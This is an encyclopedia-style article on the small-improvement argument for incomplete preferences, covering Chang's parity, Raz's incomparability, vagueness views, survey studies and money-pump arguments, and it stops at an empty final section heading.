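# The small-improvement argument for incomplete preferences and parity

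## How the argument works and what it assumes

The small-improvement argument belongs to the philosophy of value and to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses. Its conclusion is that two options can fail to be equally good even though neither is better than the other. Length is different, because two sticks must be the same length if neither is longer. It is natural to expect careers, meals or job candidates to compare in the same way as lengths.

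In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) gave the argument its name and a well-known example. Someone must choose between a career as a corporate lawyer and a career as a philosopher, and the details of the example make it as plausible as possible that neither career is better. The lawyer's salary then rises by $1,000. The higher-paid legal career is better than the original legal career, but it does not seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been equally good at first, the extra money should have made the legal career better.

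A is the original legal career, A+ is the same career with the extra money, and B is the philosophical career. The extra money is a *sweetening*, a small change that makes an option certainly better in one respect that matters. A− is A after a *souring*, a small change that makes an option certainly worse in one such respect. The choice between A and B is a *hard case* because each option is better in some relevant respects and there is no obvious truth about which is better overall.

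Decision theorists usually describe the chooser's attitudes rather than the worth of the careers. A person who is *indifferent* between A and B regards them as equal, so any sweetening of A makes her prefer it to B. A person with a *preferential gap* also prefers neither, but some sweetenings or sourings still leave her without a preference. The would-be lawyer seems to have a gap. Standard decision theory rules out gaps because one of its axioms is *completeness*: for any two options, an agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Another axiom is *transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. The small-improvement argument uses transitivity to argue against completeness.

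### Versions about preference and versions about value

The small-improvement argument is older than its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* finds a hint of it in the statistician Leonard Savage's work of 1954, and a full version in a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited it to Howard Raiffa. Both concerned preferences, as did a case that Ronald de Sousa published in 1974, about a woman who seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. De Sousa then raises the offer to $1,500. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were indifferent between her virtue and $1,000, she would have to prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she does not. De Sousa preferred to call the alternatives incomparable.

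Joseph Raz moved the argument from preferences to judgments of value in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In his example, a person chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong applied the same reasoning to the strength of moral requirements. Chang's version, like Raz's, concerns value, always in some stated respect, such as goodness as a career.

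The value and preference versions of the argument have different weak points. A value version has to account for the fact that people can be wrong about which career is better. People are less often wrong about what they prefer, but a preference version needs the further premise that people with gaps in their preferences are making no mistake. Without that premise, the existence of such people would not count against an axiom about *rational* preference. A preference version also depends on what "preference" means. Economists often equate it with actual choice, and a person made to choose between A and B will take one of them even if they have a gap. The argument is easier to state if a preference is a state of mind that explains choices.

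### The derivation

In terms of value the argument runs as follows.

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A. (Premise)
2. A+ is better than A. (Premise)
3. A+ is not better than B. (Premise)
4. Suppose that A and B are equally good.
5. Then A+ is better than B. (From 2 and 4, **by transitivity**)
6. Line 5 contradicts line 3, so A and B are not equally good.
7. Therefore A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good. (From 1 and 6)

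The preference version of the argument replaces "better than" with "preferred to" and "equally good" with "indifferent". Line 7 then describes a preferential gap, so completeness is false.

The argument uses transitivity twice, both times at line 5. First, A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B because the two are equal, so A+ is at least as good as B. Second, if B were also at least as good as A+, then A would be too, which contradicts line 2. So A+ is strictly better than B. The argument does not need full transitivity. Martin van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024) proved in *Small amendment arguments* that, for these three options, it is necessary and sufficient that anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other. They also showed that a souring of A (A−) would work in place of the sweetening A+. If A is better than A− but B is not, then A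 and B are not equal, provided that equals are better than the same things.

Some presentations of the argument leave its use of transitivity unstated. In *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) hold that elementary logic is enough. They write "A = B" and substitute B for A in the second premise, which then contradicts the third. Thomas Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that the equals sign does not stand for identity here, since two equally good careers are still two different careers. The claim that one can replace the other in every comparison is a substantial claim about value, and it entails the form of transitivity that line 5 uses.

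Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner, in discussion with Chang, questioned the second premise, which looks the safest. Perhaps an extra $1,000 makes the legal career better *as a legal career* without making it better as a career, in which case the standard of comparison has changed partway through the argument. Chang answers by using the narrower standard from the start and comparing two legal careers, one in public-interest law and one in corporate law. An extra $1,000 for the public-interest lawyer need not settle that choice either.

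### Keeping completeness instead

Raleigh's main objection is that the same premises can equally be used to argue against transitivity. If we keep the three premises and assume completeness, the chooser must be indifferent between A and B, since she prefers neither. She prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, but she does not prefer A+ to B, so her preferences are not transitive. The example shows that the three premises cannot all be true together with transitivity and completeness, but it does not show which of these assumptions to give up.

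The reversed reading also leaves the chooser able to choose. Suppose she prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B and between A+ and B. As van Hees and colleagues observe, this ranking is complete and contains no cycle of strict preferences. If she is offered all three options, she can take A+ or B, because she considers each at least as good as the other two.

Any reason to choose between the axioms has to come from elsewhere, and Raleigh surveys the candidates. Philosophers have defended both axioms with money pumps, series of trades that leave an agent avoidably worse off. Critics of transitivity have devised long chains of options in which each step looks acceptable but the whole does not, and others have argued that different features of an option matter in different comparisons. Larry Temkin's work gives that idea a theoretical basis: if an option has value only relative to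 what it is being compared with, intransitive rankings are less strange. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl defend completeness by appealing to how comparative words work in language. The economist Robert Aumann doubted completeness, and in 1962 called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity.

There is a stronger case for that leaning than the survey suggests, at least where preferences are concerned. Indifference, as defined above, means that any sweetening would create a preference. The chooser in the reversed argument is not indifferent in that sense, because adding $1,000 did not give her a preference. She is "indifferent" only in the weaker sense of preferring neither option, and in that sense everyone with a preferential gap is indifferent too. The reversed argument therefore preserves completeness only by widening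 "indifferent" to cover the cases that were supposed to refute it. The problem is plainer with value, because B would have to be exactly as good as both A and A+, although A+ is better than A. Someone with Temkin's view of value can accept this. Anyone who thinks that equally good things have the same amount of value will find it very hard to accept, and will more naturally run the argument in its original direction.

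### The objection from ignorance

Donald Regan rejects the premises in his 1989 reply to Raz. He argued that a fully rational person would never be justified in making all three judgments at once, and that she should conclude only that she does not know how A and B compare.

Suppose the philosophical career is better by a margin worth $5,000 a year, but nobody can detect a margin that small. Then the first premise is false. A+ is still worse than B, by $4,000, but the chooser sees no clear winner before or after the raise, so she reports exactly the judgments the argument starts from. If the careers are instead exactly equal, the third premise is false, because the raise makes law the better choice and she has failed to notice. Chang calls the objection simple but powerful, and in 2002 she thought no defender of incomparability had adequately answered it. She offers three replies.

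The first is a case in which ignorance is implausible. You taste a cup of coffee, sharp and full-bodied, and a cup of jasmine tea, soothing and fragrant. Neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. The question is only how the drinks taste *to you*, and your judgment about that carries special authority, so it is unclear what fact you could be missing. Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee may have faded by the time you taste the tea. To avoid this problem, Chang switches to a blue dress and a red dress, both in view at once, and asks which you like better.

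If one grants the authority, this reply establishes at least one kind of case, which is all the bare conclusion needs. But a sceptic can concede every case of taste and still insist that two careers, or two just distributions of wealth, always stand in one of the three familiar relations, whether or not anyone can tell which.

Chang's second reply therefore uses a case without that kind of authority. A philosophy department must decide which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more philosophical talent in her writings so far. The committee reads everything, argues about it, collects opinions from around the world, and concludes that neither has shown more. Chang argues that the members have positive evidence that neither candidate is better, and are not just uncertain which one is. She adds that anyone who says they are wrong must explain why careful people make this mistake so regularly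 in such cases.

The demand is fair, but it can be at least partly met. If Aye were slightly better than Bea, and the committee could judge talent only coarsely, its members would have the same evidence and might well feel the same confidence. They also would not be swayed by one more good article by Bea. The example makes Regan's diagnosis look less inevitable but does not rule it out.

In the third reply, Chang asks us to accept a general claim rather than a judgment about a particular pair: when options are this different, some improvements are too small to turn an option from worse than another into better than it. A one-dollar raise is plausibly one of them. Suppose the legal career varies only in pay, and that, to use illustrative salaries, it is worse than the philosophical career at $40,000 a year and better at $200,000. If the pay rises from $40,000 one dollar at a time and law is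 either worse or better at every step, then some single dollar must turn it from worse to better, which the general claim rules out. So at some salary, say $90,000, law is neither worse nor better.

If the two careers were equal at $90,000, fifty cents more would make law better than philosophy, and fifty cents less would make it worse. A one-dollar raise, from $89,999.50 to $90,000.50, would then again take law from worse to better, which the argument assumes a dollar can't do. So the careers are not equal at that salary, and none of the three relations holds.

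The argument doesn't require anyone to know which salary it is, so doubts about particular comparisons don't undermine it. Regan's side must now deny the general claim and say that one particular dollar makes the whole difference, though no one could ever find out which. That is uncomfortable to believe, but philosophers have believed something similar about baldness, that the loss of one particular hair makes a man bald. The similarity suggests that the argument may rely on the vagueness of "better". Chang acknowledges this worry and answers it separately.

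### What people say when asked

The argument rests on judgments that philosophers find natural. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) tested whether other people share them. They recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked each whether A is better than B, worse, or neither, and the same about A+ and B and about A+ and A. One group of 99 compared a successful career in law with one in art, where the sweetening was two extra holidays. A control group of 97 compared careers at two similar law firms. In a second study, 105 people chose between going out with friends and doing sport, and 104 between two fitness clubs, with a dollar as the sweetening.

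Among people who had called the two law firms neither better nor worse, 85% favoured the firm that added the holidays, but among those who had said the same of law and art, only 21% then favoured law. Similarly, 77% favoured the improved fitness club, while 60% of those torn between friends and sport remained torn.

In 2017 the same researchers asked people to supply their own hard cases. For these, 151 participants named two drinks, two events or two courses of study, and 161 named two countries to live in for either one year or 25. The table gives the results for the second and third questions. In the two 2016 rows, the third column counts only people who initially had no preference between A and B.

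| Year | Choice | Neither A+ nor B better | Of these, A+ better than A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Law or art, two holidays added | 33 of 42 (79%) | 20 of 33 (61%) |
| 2016 | Friends or sport, $1 added | 60% | 71% |
| 2017 | Two drinks, 5% discount | 38% | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| 2017 | Two events, 5% discount | 37% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| 2017 | Two courses of study, 5% discount | 51% | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| 2017 | Two countries for one year, $1 a week | 39 of 83 (47%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
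| 2017 | Two countries for 25 years, $1 a week | 42 of 78 (54%) | 22 of 42 (52%) |

The last column is surprising because the argument requires people to say that A+ is better than A, which seems obvious, yet most did not say so in the low-stakes cases of 2017. Most did in the 2016 choice between friends and sport. Reuter and Messerli conclude that the full pattern appears mainly when a decision is important, although the difference between one year abroad and 25 fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.084). In a control, 103 other people compared only A+ with A, and between 85% and 91% said that A+ was better, so people do think a discount is an improvement. After calling two drinks "neither better nor worse", many of the original participants seem to have kept using the phrase to mean that the difference was too small to matter. Some may have meant the same when they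 compared A+ with B, in which case those answers are poor evidence of a gap. The safest figure counts only people who gave all three answers the argument requires, which for law and art is 20 of the original 99.

Messerli and Reuter describe those 20 as violating transitivity, which can be confusing because they mean *negative transitivity*. This principle says that if A+ is not better than B, and B is not better than A, then A+ is not better than A. A person with a preferential gap violates it but still satisfies transitivity as defined above. Her answers are incoherent only if we already assume completeness.

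The participants may simply have been unsure which option they preferred. Messerli and Reuter think it implausible that people would still be unsure after one option was sweetened, which would be persuasive if the hidden differences were tiny. In a further survey, however, 71 people with no preference between law and architecture said how many extra holidays would make them prefer one of the two, and the average was about nine. If people can be that uncertain about their own preferences, two extra holidays would not remove the uncertainty. The wording of the questions also makes it hard to rule out uncertainty. The 2017 instructions asked for options where "YOU could not tell" which was better, which is close to asking for cases of ignorance, and participants could not answer "I don't know" or "exactly equal" instead of "neither better nor worse".

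The surveys count against the objection that only philosophers distinguish hard cases from ties. Ordinary respondents treat a choice between law and art quite differently from a choice between two law firms. But the participants were imagining choices rather than living with them, as Reuter and Messerli acknowledge. Even sincere and settled answers would only describe the preferences people have. Surveys cannot settle whether a person may rationally keep such preferences, or whether completeness or transitivity should give way if she does, because these are questions about norms.

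## Incomparability, parity or vagueness

The small-improvement argument concludes that A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good. Philosophers who accept this conclusion disagree about what follows from it. Joseph Raz concluded that the options are incomparable, while Ruth Chang thinks they are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity. Other philosophers do not accept the conclusion, because they think that "better" is vague and that hard cases are borderline cases of it.

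### Raz on choosing without a ranking

Raz calls two options incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good, so his conclusion that the two careers are incomparable follows from the argument without further premises. He doesn't have to posit a hidden fact about which career is better or an unfamiliar relation between them, but he does have to explain how anyone can choose sensibly between incomparable options.

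Luke Elson's *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* sets out Raz's answer. Raz denies that people normally do whatever they believe the strongest reasons support. On his "classical conception" of action, an option is *rationally eligible* if it is not worse than another, and the person simply chooses one of the eligible options. Someone who becomes a lawyer rather than a philosopher can point to the salary and the interesting work, which are good reasons even though they do not defeat the reasons for philosophy. This fits ordinary experience, since few people would say that she made a mistake, or that she would have made one by choosing philosophy.

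Chang objects that a choice between two options can be justified only if they are comparable, so on Raz's view many of the most important choices in life could not be rationally justified. But a choice may be justified if there are good reasons for the option and nothing better is available, which can be true of both careers even if they are incomparable. Martijn Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, adds that parity would not help, because reason does not favour either of two options that are on a par. The case for parity therefore has to show that the options are comparable, and cannot rest on the benefits of believing that they are.

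### A fourth relation

When neither of two things is better and they are not equally good, Raz infers that they are incomparable. This inference depends on what Chang calls the *Trichotomy Thesis*: for any two comparable things, either one is better or they are equally good. Chang rejects the thesis and proposes that some things are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equally good.

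Raz and Chang seem to disagree about more than how to use the word "incomparable", although Chang is wrong by definition if it just means that none of the three relations holds. She asks us to imagine someone who recognises only "better" and "worse", and who therefore calls two equally good things incomparable. We would say that he has overlooked a way in which things can compare, not just that he has picked an odd definition. Chang suspects that the rest of us have overlooked one too.

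Chang distinguishes positive from negative value relations in order to state the disagreement neutrally. A positive relation, such as "better than", "at least as good as" or "a whole lot worse than", is a way in which two things are related. A negative relation, such as "not worse than", is only a way in which they are not related. Two things are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, and incomparable if only negative ones do. Because this definition leaves open how many positive relations there are, Raz and Chang can both use it and still disagree about whether there is a fourth besides "better than", "worse than" and "equally good".

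It does not explain what parity is, however, and Chang's 2002 case for parity works by eliminating the alternatives. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A is better than B if rationality requires us to prefer A, and the two are on a par if we may prefer A and may equally well prefer B. If the two careers are on a par, one person may prefer law and another philosophy without either being mistaken. Both must prefer the higher-paid legal career to the original one, but they may still prefer philosophy to the higher-paid one.

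Rabinowicz's analysis makes parity easier to understand but also makes it look less special as a fourth value relation. A person can take four attitudes to a pair of options: preferring the first, preferring the second, being indifferent, or having a preferential gap. If value relations differ in which of these attitudes are permissible, and at least one always is, there are 15 possible relations. The analysis also brings parity close to Raz's view, since a permission to prefer either option is much like a permission to choose either.

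### The Chaining Argument

Chang's main argument for comparability concerns the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She assumes that the small-improvement argument applies to them, and she also uses an invented, very bad sculptor called Talentlessi.

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because he is more creative.
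3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small change in one respect.
4. A small change of this kind cannot make Mozart incomparable with a sculptor if he was comparable with the one before.
5. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.
6. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but not by any of the three familiar relations.

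Line 4 applies what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. According to this principle, when two things are valuable in very different ways, "a small unidimensional difference cannot trigger incomparability where before there was comparability". Chang finds it hard to believe that making a sculptor very slightly worse in one respect could make him comparable with Mozart. The argument does not rely on the controversial assumption that two things must be comparable with each other if both are comparable with a third. That assumption would give the conclusion at once, since Mozart and Michelangelo are both comparable with Talentlessi.

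Chang allows an exception to her principle. If one person's well-being cannot be compared with another's, we might rank situations by a Pareto rule, on which one situation is better than another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If your well-being is 10 and mine is 9 in one situation, and yours is 9 and mine is 10 in another, the two are incomparable. If your well-being in the second situation then rises from 9 to 10, that situation becomes better than the first, so a single unit makes an incomparable pair comparable. Chang therefore restricts her principle to cases where we can balance the relevant considerations against each other.

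The restriction concedes a great deal, because Raz can deny that musical and sculptural creativity can be balanced. Boot illustrates the difficulty using careers scored for salary and working environment. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for environment, career B scores 5 and 10, and career C scores 1 and 5. C is worse than B in both respects, so we can rank them without balancing salary against environment. If C's salary score rises one point at a time, it eventually passes B's, and comparing the two careers then requires a trade-off. Starting instead from a career that scores 6 and 5 would not help a defender of Chang, because judging that career worse than B already assumes that salary and environment can be balanced.

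Talentlessi may be a slightly better sculptor than Mozart, but the advantage is small enough to ignore. Boot argues that this is why Mozart and Talentlessi are easy to compare, and that we can therefore infer little from their case about how Mozart compares with Michelangelo, whose advantage as a sculptor is too large to ignore.

Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument may be a *sorites*, a fallacy that exploits vague words. Someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so it seems to follow that someone with a million pounds is not rich. Chang replies that comparability does not seem to come in degrees, and that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case. Elson points out that an incomparabilist can agree about Mozart and Michelangelo. They may be clearly incomparable, as a millionaire is clearly rich, while some sculptors further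 down the series are borderline cases of being comparable with Mozart. Chang's principle would then seem true for the same reason that "one more pound never makes a person rich" does.

If the series instead has a sharp boundary, the principle is false, and Chang would need an independent argument that no such boundary exists. Elson does not claim to have refuted parity. A millionaire is obviously rich, so we know that the argument about the pounds goes wrong, but it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

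Henrik Andersson (2016), in *Parity and Comparability*, similarly objects that the principle begs the question and leaves very little room for incomparability. Almost anything can be made clearly worse than a given thing by enough small steps, so if none of those steps can affect comparability, few things are incomparable. The Chaining Argument shows what a believer in parity should say about the series, but it gives Raz little reason to change his mind.

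### Hard cases as borderline cases

John Broome defends the vagueness view in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz. In the earlier example, the legal career is worse than the philosophical one at a low salary and better at a high salary. On Broome's view, it is indeterminate at the salaries in between whether law is better, worse or equally good, just as it is indeterminate whether some people with thinning hair are bald.

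Broome explains this with *supervaluationism*. A vague word has many acceptable *sharpenings*, or ways of making it precise. One sharpening of "better career" might give more weight to pay and another to independence. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither otherwise. On every sharpening, law is better, worse or equal, so it is true that one of the three relations holds, but not true of any particular one.

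Vagueness explains why a small raise does not settle which career is better, just as losing one more hair usually leaves a borderline bald man borderline. It also shows where the small-improvement argument goes wrong. On any sharpening of "better than" where neither career is better, the two are equal, so the raise makes law better. At least one premise is therefore false on every sharpening. We fail to notice because each premise ("A is not better than B", "B is not better than A" and "A+ is not better than B") is true on some sharpenings.

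Flanigan and Halstead (2018) point out in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism, and Incomparability* that the premises are more defensible if they are reworded. A supervaluationist accepts that it is *not true* that A is better than B, that B is better than A, or that they are equally good. But the reworded premises imply only that none of the three relations definitely holds, which the vagueness view implies anyway.

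The best reason to accept the vagueness view is its simplicity. Everyone already needs vagueness to explain words like "bald", and if it also explains hard cases, we don't need incomparability or a fourth relation. Elson argues in *Incommensurability as Vagueness* that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of hard cases. Raz accepted that comparisons can be indeterminate, but he thought that some options are also incomparable.

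### Broome's collapsing principle

Broome has argued that Raz cannot have both. His argument rests on the *collapsing principle*, which he proposed in 1997 for all comparatives. Applied to "better", it implies that if it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then it is true that X is better than Y. Broome reasons that X has an advantage over Y, because we can rule out that Y is better but cannot rule out that X is, and that any such advantage should be enough to make X better.

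Suppose law and philosophy are incomparable across a range of middle salaries. The principle then leads to a problem in the following steps.

1. At the middle salaries it is false that law is better, false that philosophy is better, and false that they are equally good. (Assumption)
2. "Better" is vague, so the range has a blurred upper edge. L is a legal career at that edge, which means that it is neither true nor false that L is better than philosophy. (Assumption)
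3. It is false that philosophy is better than L, because L pays more than the careers in the middle range and philosophy is not better than those.
4. Then it is true that L is better than philosophy. (From 2 and 3, by the collapsing principle)
5. Line 4 contradicts line 2.

The same reasoning applies to the lower edge. So any zone of incomparability must have perfectly sharp edges, which is hard to believe of a word like "better". Broome concludes that there is no such zone, only borderline cases. The principle allows borderline cases because in them neither "law is better" nor "philosophy is better" is false.

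Parity faces the same difficulty as incomparability, because it too requires a zone where all three familiar relations are false. The argument also threatens the reply to Chang that Elson offers incomparabilists, because that reply relies on a vague boundary.

However, Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* offers a counterexample to the collapsing principle. Suppose he prefers holidays in large countries to holidays in countries that are not large, and nothing else about size matters to him. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is a better destination than France, but not false that France is better than Ireland. The collapsing principle therefore implies that France is definitely better. But only a large country can be better than Ireland, so France would have to be definitely large, when it is only a borderline case.

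Broome now accepts this counterexample, though he calls the property contrived and thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, Gustafsson (2018) denies that Elson has derived a contradiction from the principle, because one could hold that a borderline large country is already better than one that is not large. He still finds the principle implausible.

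Andersson and Herlitz (2018), in *A More Plausible Collapsing Principle*, try to repair the collapsing principle by weakening it. On their version, which Erik Carlson had also suggested, X's advantage shows only that X is at least as good as Y, but this is enough to restore the argument. Suppose two legal careers both seem to be borderline cases of being better than a career in philosophy, and one is better paid than the other. The weaker principle implies that the worse-paid one is at least as good as philosophy, so the better-paid one is definitely better than philosophy and not a borderline case. Broome sees no independent reason to believe the weaker principle.

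Broome relies instead on the idea that a legal career should come steadily closer to being better than philosophy as its salary rises. Vagueness allows for this, because a higher salary makes law better on more sharpenings. In a zone of incomparability, the claim that a career is better than philosophy is equally false for every career. Broome calls this evidence inconclusive. Chang, in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, doubts that careers can always be arranged on such a scale, since a change in one respect may bring in a new kind of value or even make the whole worse. *Incommensurability and vagueness* (Rabinowicz 2009) shows how to add vagueness to a formal model that allows for incommensurable values. Vagueness at the edges is therefore compatible with incomparability or parity in the middle, unless there is a better argument than the collapsing principle.

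### Whether a coin toss can settle a hard case

Chang has two arguments that hard cases are not borderline cases. One is that the two kinds of case seem different to us. If Herbert is borderline bald, we are as willing to call him not bald as bald. But when the appointments committee compares Aye and Bea, its members are inclined to judge that Aye has not shown more talent, and are not also inclined to judge that she has.

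This contrast is less clear than Chang needs. Many people would say "not really" if asked whether Herbert is bald, but they would also be reluctant to say that he isn't. Similarly, the committee members may be declining to call Aye more talented because it is not definitely true that she is, as the vagueness view predicts.

Chang's other argument is that an arbitrary choice can settle a borderline case of a vague predicate but not a hard comparison. Suppose Jack has to sort people into a "bald" pile and a "not bald" pile. He knows all the facts, and nothing depends on the result. He may toss a coin for Herbert, who is a borderline case, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they do not really disagree. But if Jack puts Mozart in the "more creative than Michelangelo" pile and Jill does not, they do disagree, and each can give arguments. A coin toss would leave open who is more creative.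 In her later paper, Chang calls what is left open "resolutional remainder".

Cristian Constantinescu and Robert Williams suggest that the question seems open only because the stakes are high, or because we know that other sensible people would decide differently. Chang replies with the example of a teacher who has to say which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the answer, but a coin toss still would not settle it. Her point is about whether the question is closed, not how anyone feels.

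Flanigan and Halstead think that earlier critics, including Ryan Wasserman and Gustafsson, have already answered Chang decisively. That seems too strong, but there is a promising reply. A coin toss does not settle whether Herbert is bald in the ordinary sense either, only which pile to put him in, and nobody cares about the piles. Chang grants that if taxes depended on baldness, people could have a substantive argument about where to draw the line. We nearly always use "better" to guide decisions, which may be why it seems so inappropriate to settle what is better with a coin toss. Chang is right that anyone who gives this reply needs an account of how vagueness works in evaluative words, and the tax example could be the start of one.

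### Vagueness as ignorance, and the grammar of "better"

According to *epistemicism*, an alternative to the supervaluationist theory of vagueness, every borderline claim is either true or false, but we cannot find out which. Flanigan and Halstead conclude that if hard cases are borderline cases and epistemicism is correct, then one of the three familiar relations always holds in them. In that case, they argue, people who find the small-improvement argument convincing think there is no ranking when there is one they cannot know.

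They add that epistemicism would be a problem for parity even if hard cases are not borderline cases. Suppose, as epistemicism implies, there is an exact point at which someone counts as creative, and the musician Elton is just above it and the singer Freddie just below. Elton is creative and Freddie is not, so Elton is more creative, although Chang would say they are on a par.

A different argument for universal comparability, based on language, uses much the same step. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that all comparative expressions obey a principle they call Comparability. For "good", this means that if each of two things is at least as good as itself, then one of them is at least as good as the other. The "if" condition excludes things the word does not apply to, such as the number four in the case of "tasty".

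Dorr and colleagues argue from the inferences that speakers treat as obviously valid. For example, they say it sounds almost contradictory to call the soup better than the salad, and the salad better than the dessert, but deny that the soup is better than the dessert. This supports transitivity. One set of their arguments for Comparability starts from *Strong Monotonicity*, the principle that if X is good and Y is not, then X is better than Y. Comparability would explain why this sounds right. Given Comparability, if X were not better than Y, then Y would be at least as good as X, and so Y would be good too.

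Strong Monotonicity is hard to reconcile with the small-improvement argument. Suppose we set the standard for a good career so that A+ just meets it and A just misses it. If B meets the standard, Strong Monotonicity implies that B is better than A. If B does not meet it, Strong Monotonicity implies that A+ is better than B. But in the small-improvement argument, B is not better than A, and A+ is not better than B.

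A defender of incomparability can reject Strong Monotonicity. Perhaps a legal career that barely counts as good need not be better than a philosophical career that falls just short of good, since the two have such different merits. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments that start from Strong Monotonicity and maintains that incomparability is possible.

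Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about comparative words, their argument doesn't show what people must prefer. Someone could accept that one of two careers must be at least as good as the other, not know which, and still have a preferential gap between them.

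## Do incomplete preferences lead to losses?

A person may have gaps in her preferences whatever the grammar of "better" requires. The best-known argument that she should not is that such gaps can lead to losses. Suppose she has an offer of a legal job at $81,000 a year (A). She may swap it for a job in philosophy (B), and if she does, she may then swap that for the same legal job at $80,000 (A−). She knows about both swaps in advance, and she has a preferential gap between philosophy and law at either salary. Her preferences therefore permit each swap. If she makes both, she is $1,000 a year worse off than if she had made neither.

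This is a money pump, and Ruth Chang described one of the same form in 1997. It does not work on someone who is indifferent between A and B, because she would prefer B to A− and refuse the second swap.

The woman's preferences permit the loss but do not require it, because she could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. If she tossed a fair coin each time, she would keep A half the time, end with B a quarter of the time and end with A− a quarter of the time. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) calls such a pump "non-forcing" and grants that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may only end up trading one job for another. A person whose preferences run in a circle is easier to exploit, as she *prefers* to make each losing trade.

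### From a permitted loss to a required one

Gustafsson thinks a better money pump can force a loss on anyone with a preferential gap. He first argues that the woman should not make even the first swap.

1. It is irrational to make both swaps knowingly, since she ends with A− when she could have kept A.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, although the person's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. (The Principle of Rational Decomposition)
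3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point. (Decision-Tree Separability)
4. So the second swap is not irrational. By then A is out of reach, and she has no preference between B and A−.
5. So if she makes both swaps, the first is irrational. (From 1, 2 and 4)
6. Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the person will in fact choose later. (The Principle of Future-Choice Independence)
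7. So the first swap is irrational even if she would go on to keep B.

The general lesson, a rule of precaution, is that she should not give up an option for a later choice between a soured version of it and something she does not prefer to the soured version. If she follows this rule, she keeps A and avoids the basic pump, but Gustafsson designs a second pump that works against someone who follows it. She again starts with the legal job at $81,000 and knows she will receive up to four offers. The salaries are illustrative.

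| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | Law at $80,000 | She gets the second offer |
| Second | Law at $79,000 | She gets the third offer |
| Third | Philosophy at $50,000 | She gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | Philosophy at $49,000 | She keeps law at $81,000 |

Suppose her gap between law and philosophy covers all these salaries. She works backwards from the fourth offer, which she might accept or refuse. At the third, refusing could leave her with philosophy at $49,000, which is worse than philosophy at $50,000, and could not bring her anything she prefers to philosophy at $50,000. Precaution therefore requires her to accept. The second offer then amounts to a choice between law at $79,000 and philosophy at $50,000, and again she might accept or refuse. At the first offer, refusing could leave her with law at $79,000 and could not bring her anything she prefers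 to law at $80,000. So she accepts, and pays $1,000 a year for a job she could have kept by refusing every offer.

The second pump also assumes that if her gap between law and philosophy survives when law is made slightly worse, it survives when philosophy is made slightly worse. Otherwise, the fourth offer would leave her with a clear preference for law. Gustafsson defends this symmetry by arguing that whatever makes the options hard to compare should keep a small change to either one from settling her preference.

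Wlodek Rabinowicz objects to step 2. He represents a person with gaps as undecided between several complete rankings. In the basic pump, one ranking might put philosophy above both legal jobs and another below both. The first ranking supports the first swap and the second supports the second, so neither choice is irrational. But no ranking puts law at $80,000 above law at $81,000, so the sequence is irrational. Gustafsson replies that a requirement on whole sequences is pointless if it never requires a person to act differently at any moment.

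Most people, however, will first object that the precaution seems strange. The woman facing four offers can keep her original job by refusing them all, so why would she pay $1,000 a year to avoid a mistake she is free not to make? She might be certain that she would refuse the fourth offer. Gustafsson answers that he assumes nothing in his derivation about how certain she is. If she has a policy that makes it irrational to take the worse philosophy job, then the policy matters because of what she turned down earlier, and step 3 is false. The dispute is therefore over Decision-Tree Separability.

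Gustafsson published another argument, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*, in 2025. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledged in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

Money pumps are also little help to anyone who wants to answer Raleigh with a reason to keep transitivity and give up completeness. Gustafsson's pump for transitivity assumes completeness, although his pump for completeness does not assume transitivity. A defender of preferential gaps who rejects the pump for completeness therefore cannot use the other pump to support transitivity.

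### Letting earlier options count

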